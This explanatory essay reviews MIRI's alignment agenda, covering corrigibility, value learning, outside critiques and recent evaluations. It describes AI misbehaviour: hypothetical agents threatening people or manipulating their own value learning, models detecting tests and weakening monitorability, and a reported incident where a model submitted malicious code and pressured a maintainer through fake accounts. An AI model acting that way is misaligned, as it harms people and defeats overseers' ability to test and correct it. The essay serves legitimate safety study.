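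Later researchers have tried different definitions and goals. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines shutdown instructability, which places requirements on the human as well as the agent. The agent must obey an order to shut down, the human must give that order whenever stopping looks better than continuing, and stopping must do no harm on average. Carey and Everitt show that these conditions protect the human from harm, but much of this protection depends on the human noticing when something is going wrong.

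*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, rather than making it indifferent to shutdown. This goal is fairly easy to specify, and an AI that escaped human control and reached its off switch would press it. But an AI that couldn't reach the switch would have the motive in the bottom row of the table, and might threaten people until they pressed it.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) proves that no single reward function can meet all of the conditions in the shutdown problem across a certain class of environments. In these environments, an agent can shut down for a reward of zero or tamper with its reward to get more than twice the normal maximum, and some disasters earn a positive reward by mistake.

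Nayebi instead scores the agent on five things: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing its task. The first counts most and the task least, and the weights differ enough that success at the task can't make up for disobedience. Nayebi proves that an agent with these scores will wait for approval and leave the switch working. If the agent learns the scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation stays within a limit that gets smaller as the errors do. The proofs also cover agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves.

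This is much stronger than any result available in 2015, but it depends on how well the scores capture what people want. The truthfulness score, for instance, measures only whether each statement is true, so an agent could still mislead people by choosing which true statements to make. Soares and colleagues had a similar worry about penalties for deception. Nayebi also proves that an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do more harm than good, unless people reliably stop it when they should.

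### Value learning

An agent that accepts correction still needs a goal, and people are bad at writing their goals down. Soares and Fallenstein imagine asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer. It steals resources, fills the natural world with robotic laboratories and kidnaps people for experiments. The programmers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but they relied on a lot of shared human knowledge to convey the "without doing anything bad" part.

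A clever enough system might work out what its operators meant, but it wouldn't necessarily act on it. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to people who learn that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraceptives. Designers have to build the system to act on its operators' intentions as well as understand them.

One possibility is to teach by example. Nobody can write a good rule for recognising cats in pictures, but a program can learn one from labelled pictures. Perhaps a program could learn to recognise good outcomes in the same way. Soares discusses the difficulties in *The Value Learning Problem*, the supporting paper for this area. The main one is that a set of examples usually fits many rules. Suppose every good example shows healthy people going about their lives, and every bad one shows people in pain. The examples fit the rule "people should live well", but they also fit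 "nobody should feel pain", which a machine could satisfy by keeping everyone sedated. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help. Soares would like a system to identify which distinctions its training data leave out and ask its operators about them.

It is also unclear what the labels should describe. If programmers label parts of the agent's model of the world, the labels may stop making sense when the agent adopts a better model, as with the diamond-maker that discovers protons. If programmers instead label the agent's observations, the agent must first work out which things in the world the labels refer to.

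Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) describes how an agent could act while it is still unsure of its goal. Dewey was looking for an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent works for a reward signal and may do best by seizing control of the signal. Dewey's agent considers many possible utility functions and updates their probabilities as it learns. It gives an action *a* the value

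V(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | *a*) × [Σ P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)]

where *h* is a possible course of events, including everything the agent observes. The inner sum runs over the utility functions *U*, and the outer sum over the possible courses of events. In words, the agent works out what might happen, scores each possibility by every utility function it considers, and gives more weight to the functions that the evidence in that possibility supports.

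The formula leaves programmers to decide what counts as evidence for a utility function, and a poor choice can give the agent a motive to influence what it learns. Armstrong examined this problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). Suppose an agent thinks its owner is equally likely to want houses or trees. It has time to build one house or plant three trees, and each counts for 1 if it is what the owner wants:

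- If the agent plants trees without asking, its expected utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
- If it asks an honest question and acts on the answer, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.
- If it asks a leading question that always gets the answer "trees", and its learning rule takes every answer at face value, its expected utility is 3.

Trees are easier to provide, so the agent asks the leading question. With a better learning rule, it would recognise that an answer it was certain to get carries no information. Its probabilities would stay at 50%, the leading question would be worth only 1.5, and the agent would do better to ask honestly. But the rule would have to distinguish honest evidence from evidence the agent has shaped, which is difficult when the evidence is what people say and do. Armstrong also describes an agent that avoids the problem through indifference, using a correction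 that cancels any gain from changing its values.

Uncertainty about values doesn't make an agent corrigible either. Soares and colleagues imagine a system programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. But the system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

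Another approach is to infer what people want from what they do. This would be fairly simple if people always chose the best way to get what they wanted, but they make mistakes. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2017), Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of preferences and a planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. For any behaviour and any preferences, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants.

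Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. These include the explanations that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, that they are perfectly anti-rational and want the opposite, and that they want nothing and just behave that way.

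The proof starts from the true explanation, which combines a person's real preferences with their real planner. A program for this explanation can calculate the person's behaviour, and a few extra lines of code turn that behaviour into one of the absurd explanations. The absurd explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the true one, and may be much simpler, since it doesn't separate what the person wants from their mistakes.

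The result doesn't make value learning impossible, since people can work out one another's wishes, at least roughly. They do this partly by relying on assumptions they couldn't get from behaviour alone, for example that someone who swears after losing a game probably wanted to win. A machine would need similar assumptions, and its programmers would have to choose them.

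## Should theory come before advanced AI? MIRI's case and its critics

### The case for theory

Many of the works in these six areas describe agents that nobody could build, such as ones with unlimited computing power. Soares and Fallenstein justify studying them with an argument about the limits of testing. They cite a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which a program searched for a circuit to produce a regular electrical signal. The circuit it found instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. The program wouldn't have found this circuit in a simulation of only the features that seemed relevant.

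A superintelligent system could find tricks that its programmers never imagined, so Soares and Fallenstein don't think good behaviour in tests is enough. Programmers also need to understand why the system will keep behaving well. That requires a precise statement of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why this particular system will solve it. The explanation has to wait until someone has designed the system, but researchers can work on the statement now.

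Soares and Fallenstein compare this work to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe argued that a machine could do arithmetic, where each step follows necessarily from the one before, but couldn't play chess, where no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, searching the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can see from the idea what their practical shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence.

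The comparison shows that an impractical ideal can be useful. But chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, while much of the agenda is an attempt to find equivalents for an agent in the real world. Soares and Fallenstein accept that practice has often come before theory, but they wrote in 2014 that when mistakes can kill people, it is "crucial that the theory come first". In the revised agenda, MIRI asks only that "certain theoretical insights come first".

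Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that met four conditions:

- Researchers could make progress immediately, without a design for a smarter-than-human system.
- Few people were already working on the problem, and ordinary AI research might not solve it.
- A solution would help people build aligned systems in particular, even if it also helped them build intelligent systems in general.
- People couldn't safely leave the problem to an early AI system.

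The last condition matters because Soares and Fallenstein expected machines to do much of the later research. People could leave computer vision to machines, since most agents would benefit from seeing better. But an agent with a motive to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to design agents that lack that motive. Other topics are hard to delegate because the task is hard to describe. A machine can look for better approximations to the rules of probability because people already know those rules, but nobody had an equally clear account of logical uncertainty.

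Soares and Fallenstein admit that their work might prove irrelevant. They argue that any early research carries this risk, and that the alternative is to try to produce all the theory at the last minute. This is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show that these are the right topics. Their conditions for choosing problems favour those that mathematicians can start on straight away, which may not be the ones that matter most for the machines people actually build.

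### Open Philanthropy's review

The most thorough outside assessment came in 2016 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had recently begun funding AI safety. MIRI sent it five results from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on reasoning about programs similar to oneself. The review therefore covered only two of the agenda's six areas.

Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now leads the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned anonymous reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety.

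The reviewers mostly found the work technically difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which gave the proof-checking software HOL a limited way to reason about its own reliability. The paper's outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done the work.

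Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. It also judged, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

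Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered the reviewers point by point. One adviser had given double Q-learning as an example of better research. Q-learning, a common way to train a program through rewards, tends to overestimate how well actions will turn out. Double Q-learning corrects this and had already improved working systems. The adviser wanted to know whether a given system behaves reasonably now, while MIRI's results were about long-run behavior. One of MIRI's conditions allowed a program to treat an unproved claim as certain, as long as it would correct any mistake given more computing time. Soares agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

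Another adviser doubted that problems about formal proof would affect real agents, which would rely mainly on rules of thumb. Soares replied that if a rule of thumb approximates an ideal that doesn't work, the rule probably won't work well either.

Soares thought two beliefs explained most of his disagreement with the advisers. He was more pessimistic than they were about aligning a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people built first. That hope has fared badly, because the leading AI systems of 2026 use deep learning, the case in which the advisers expected MIRI's theory to help least.

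Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It was unsure of its own judgement, partly because few people were clearly qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early role in explaining the alignment problem.

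MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" when it announced the grant, but said that two of the criticised papers had led directly to logical induction. Soares explains that one paper gave a way to respect known logical relationships, for example by ensuring that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The other gave a way to learn statistical patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. He says that simple versions of the two methods didn't fit together, and that the attempt to combine them produced logical induction.

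This defence soon looked stronger. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, largely because a leading machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very favourably. But Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, based on its advisers' views on balance. The review was better evidence that MIRI could produce good theory than that the theory would make AI safer.

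### Would the theory apply to real systems?

In 2017 Dewey explained these doubts in more detail, assessing the agenda's four areas on reliable reasoning, which MIRI calls "highly reliable agent designs". Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But Dewey couldn't find a case in which anyone had used a complete mathematical description of an AI system to prevent or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the closest examples of MIRI's kind of theory, and neither seemed to have been useful in this way. Two accomplished researchers said that AIXI had inspired their work, but Dewey considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

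Dewey preferred training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach based largely on Christiano's writing. Christiano argued that a system needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they wouldn't approve of being killed. In his view, if it roughly understands what they want, it will ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, and so improve over time. Dewey was about 75% confident that this kind of research was more promising than MIRI's.

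Dewey thought MIRI's theory would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity and other alignment research made little progress. Allowing for progress elsewhere, he put the chance at about 10%. He still thought this justified funding some of the work, since few others were likely to pay for it.

Soares replied that small mistakes early in a design can be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security flaws. Soares also pointed to probability theory, which helps researchers understand machine learning methods even when no program follows it exactly.

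Dewey also saw the theory's lack of support among AI researchers as evidence against it. This evidence is hard to interpret, because MIRI had deliberately chosen neglected problems. But prominent researchers had taken up corrigibility and value learning, which were part of the same agenda, so MIRI's outsider status can't fully explain the lack of interest in the rest. The dispute continued for years, and *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls the approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

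### Another reading list and a second agenda

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, gave students a broader reading list. According to the *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, CHAI opened in August 2016 with a $5.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy and published the list that December. The *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* has 14 categories and rates works by priority from 1 (highest) to 5.

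CHAI's categories include introductory machine learning, current methods, robustness, cognitive science and moral theory. The works marked 1 include a textbook on deep learning and the 2012 paper that showed how well neural networks could recognise images. CHAI says that nobody knows how future AI will work, but that researchers still need a solid understanding of current methods. None of the six headings in MIRI's bibliography covers those methods.

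CHAI included MIRI's theory, giving a 1 to the short version of "Logical Induction" and a 2 to the technical agenda, "Corrigibility", "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" and "The Value Learning Problem". Its reason was that theory can reduce the need for trial and error where testing is difficult or expensive, which is close to MIRI's own reason. But CHAI treated this work as one part of a researcher's education, while MIRI gave it four of its six headings.

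MIRI had also begun to work on machine learning. In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out a second agenda for systems that resemble those of the time but are far more capable. They describe eight problems:

- noticing when the training data don't settle a question
- imitating people who are doing difficult tasks
- helping a human overseer judge the system's work
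- pursuing goals about the world instead of about sensor readings
- learning concepts that exclude strange borderline cases
- limiting side effects
- stopping once a goal is well enough achieved
- removing motives to deceive people or compete for resources

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a well-known story about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to detect brightness. A better system would detect that its training data included no American tanks in sunshine and request a label for such an image, which would rule out brightness as the distinguishing feature.

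Existing methods could choose questions in this way, but they usually relied on strong assumptions, such as that new examples would resemble the training data. That assumption fails if the Soviets learn about the system and disguise their tanks. Taylor and colleagues also wanted much stronger guarantees than usual, for instance that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, so a method that is right 95% of the time wouldn't be good enough.

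The second agenda focuses on specifying goals and tolerating mistakes rather than reliable reasoning. Taylor and colleagues still considered the original agenda valuable, but their own topics were closer to other AI researchers' work.

### Evidence from current AI systems

Soares and Fallenstein's warning about testing has held up well now that developers have to judge whether very capable systems are safe. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how it trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour. But it acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

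Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, but it exposes a serious weakness, since limited ability will offer less reassurance as models improve.

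Tests are also less informative if a model suspects that it is being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Developers also use other AI systems to monitor a model's actions and written reasoning while it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

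An incident during AISI's testing bears on Christiano's argument. In July 2026 an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model was no less likely to attack, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, and one scenario can't show that training on human approval will fail. But the result supports Soares and Fallenstein's warning that a system can understand what people want without acting on it.

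These findings support MIRI's view of the problem, since they show that tests and monitoring leave important gaps. They don't show that a theory of logical uncertainty or self-trust, as MIRI proposes, would fill those gaps.

There is little sign so far that this theory has helped developers make language models safer. The closest application may be the 2025 paper on policy-conditioned policies. It draws on the same idea of programs that read one another, using language models to interpret strategies written as code. But it is about cooperation between programs, not whether a trained model has the right goals. Nayebi's 2026 proofs about corrigibility are closer to the safety problem, though they depend on giving an agent the right scores.

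MIRI's descriptions of problems have had more influence than its solutions. Yudkowsky expected something like this before the 2016 review. In an email that Soares published with the replies, Yudkowsky wrote that most of the benefit would come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were unsolved, and from the simpler features of any solution. He didn't expect complicated details to carry over to real AI. CHAI's work on the off switch fits this prediction well, since it takes up the shutdown problem but uses a different framework.

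### MIRI's later strategy

MIRI became less hopeful about technical research. At the end of 2020 it said that a research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In a strategy update in January 2024, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy first, public communication second and research third. MIRI had grown more doubtful that alignment research would succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. It therefore wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems much better, and it saw public communication as a way to build support for that agreement.

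This was a large change in MIRI's work, but it is consistent with the 2014 argument. If understanding has to come before smarter-than-human AI, people can either speed up the research or delay the AI. MIRI spent years on the research before making delay its priority.
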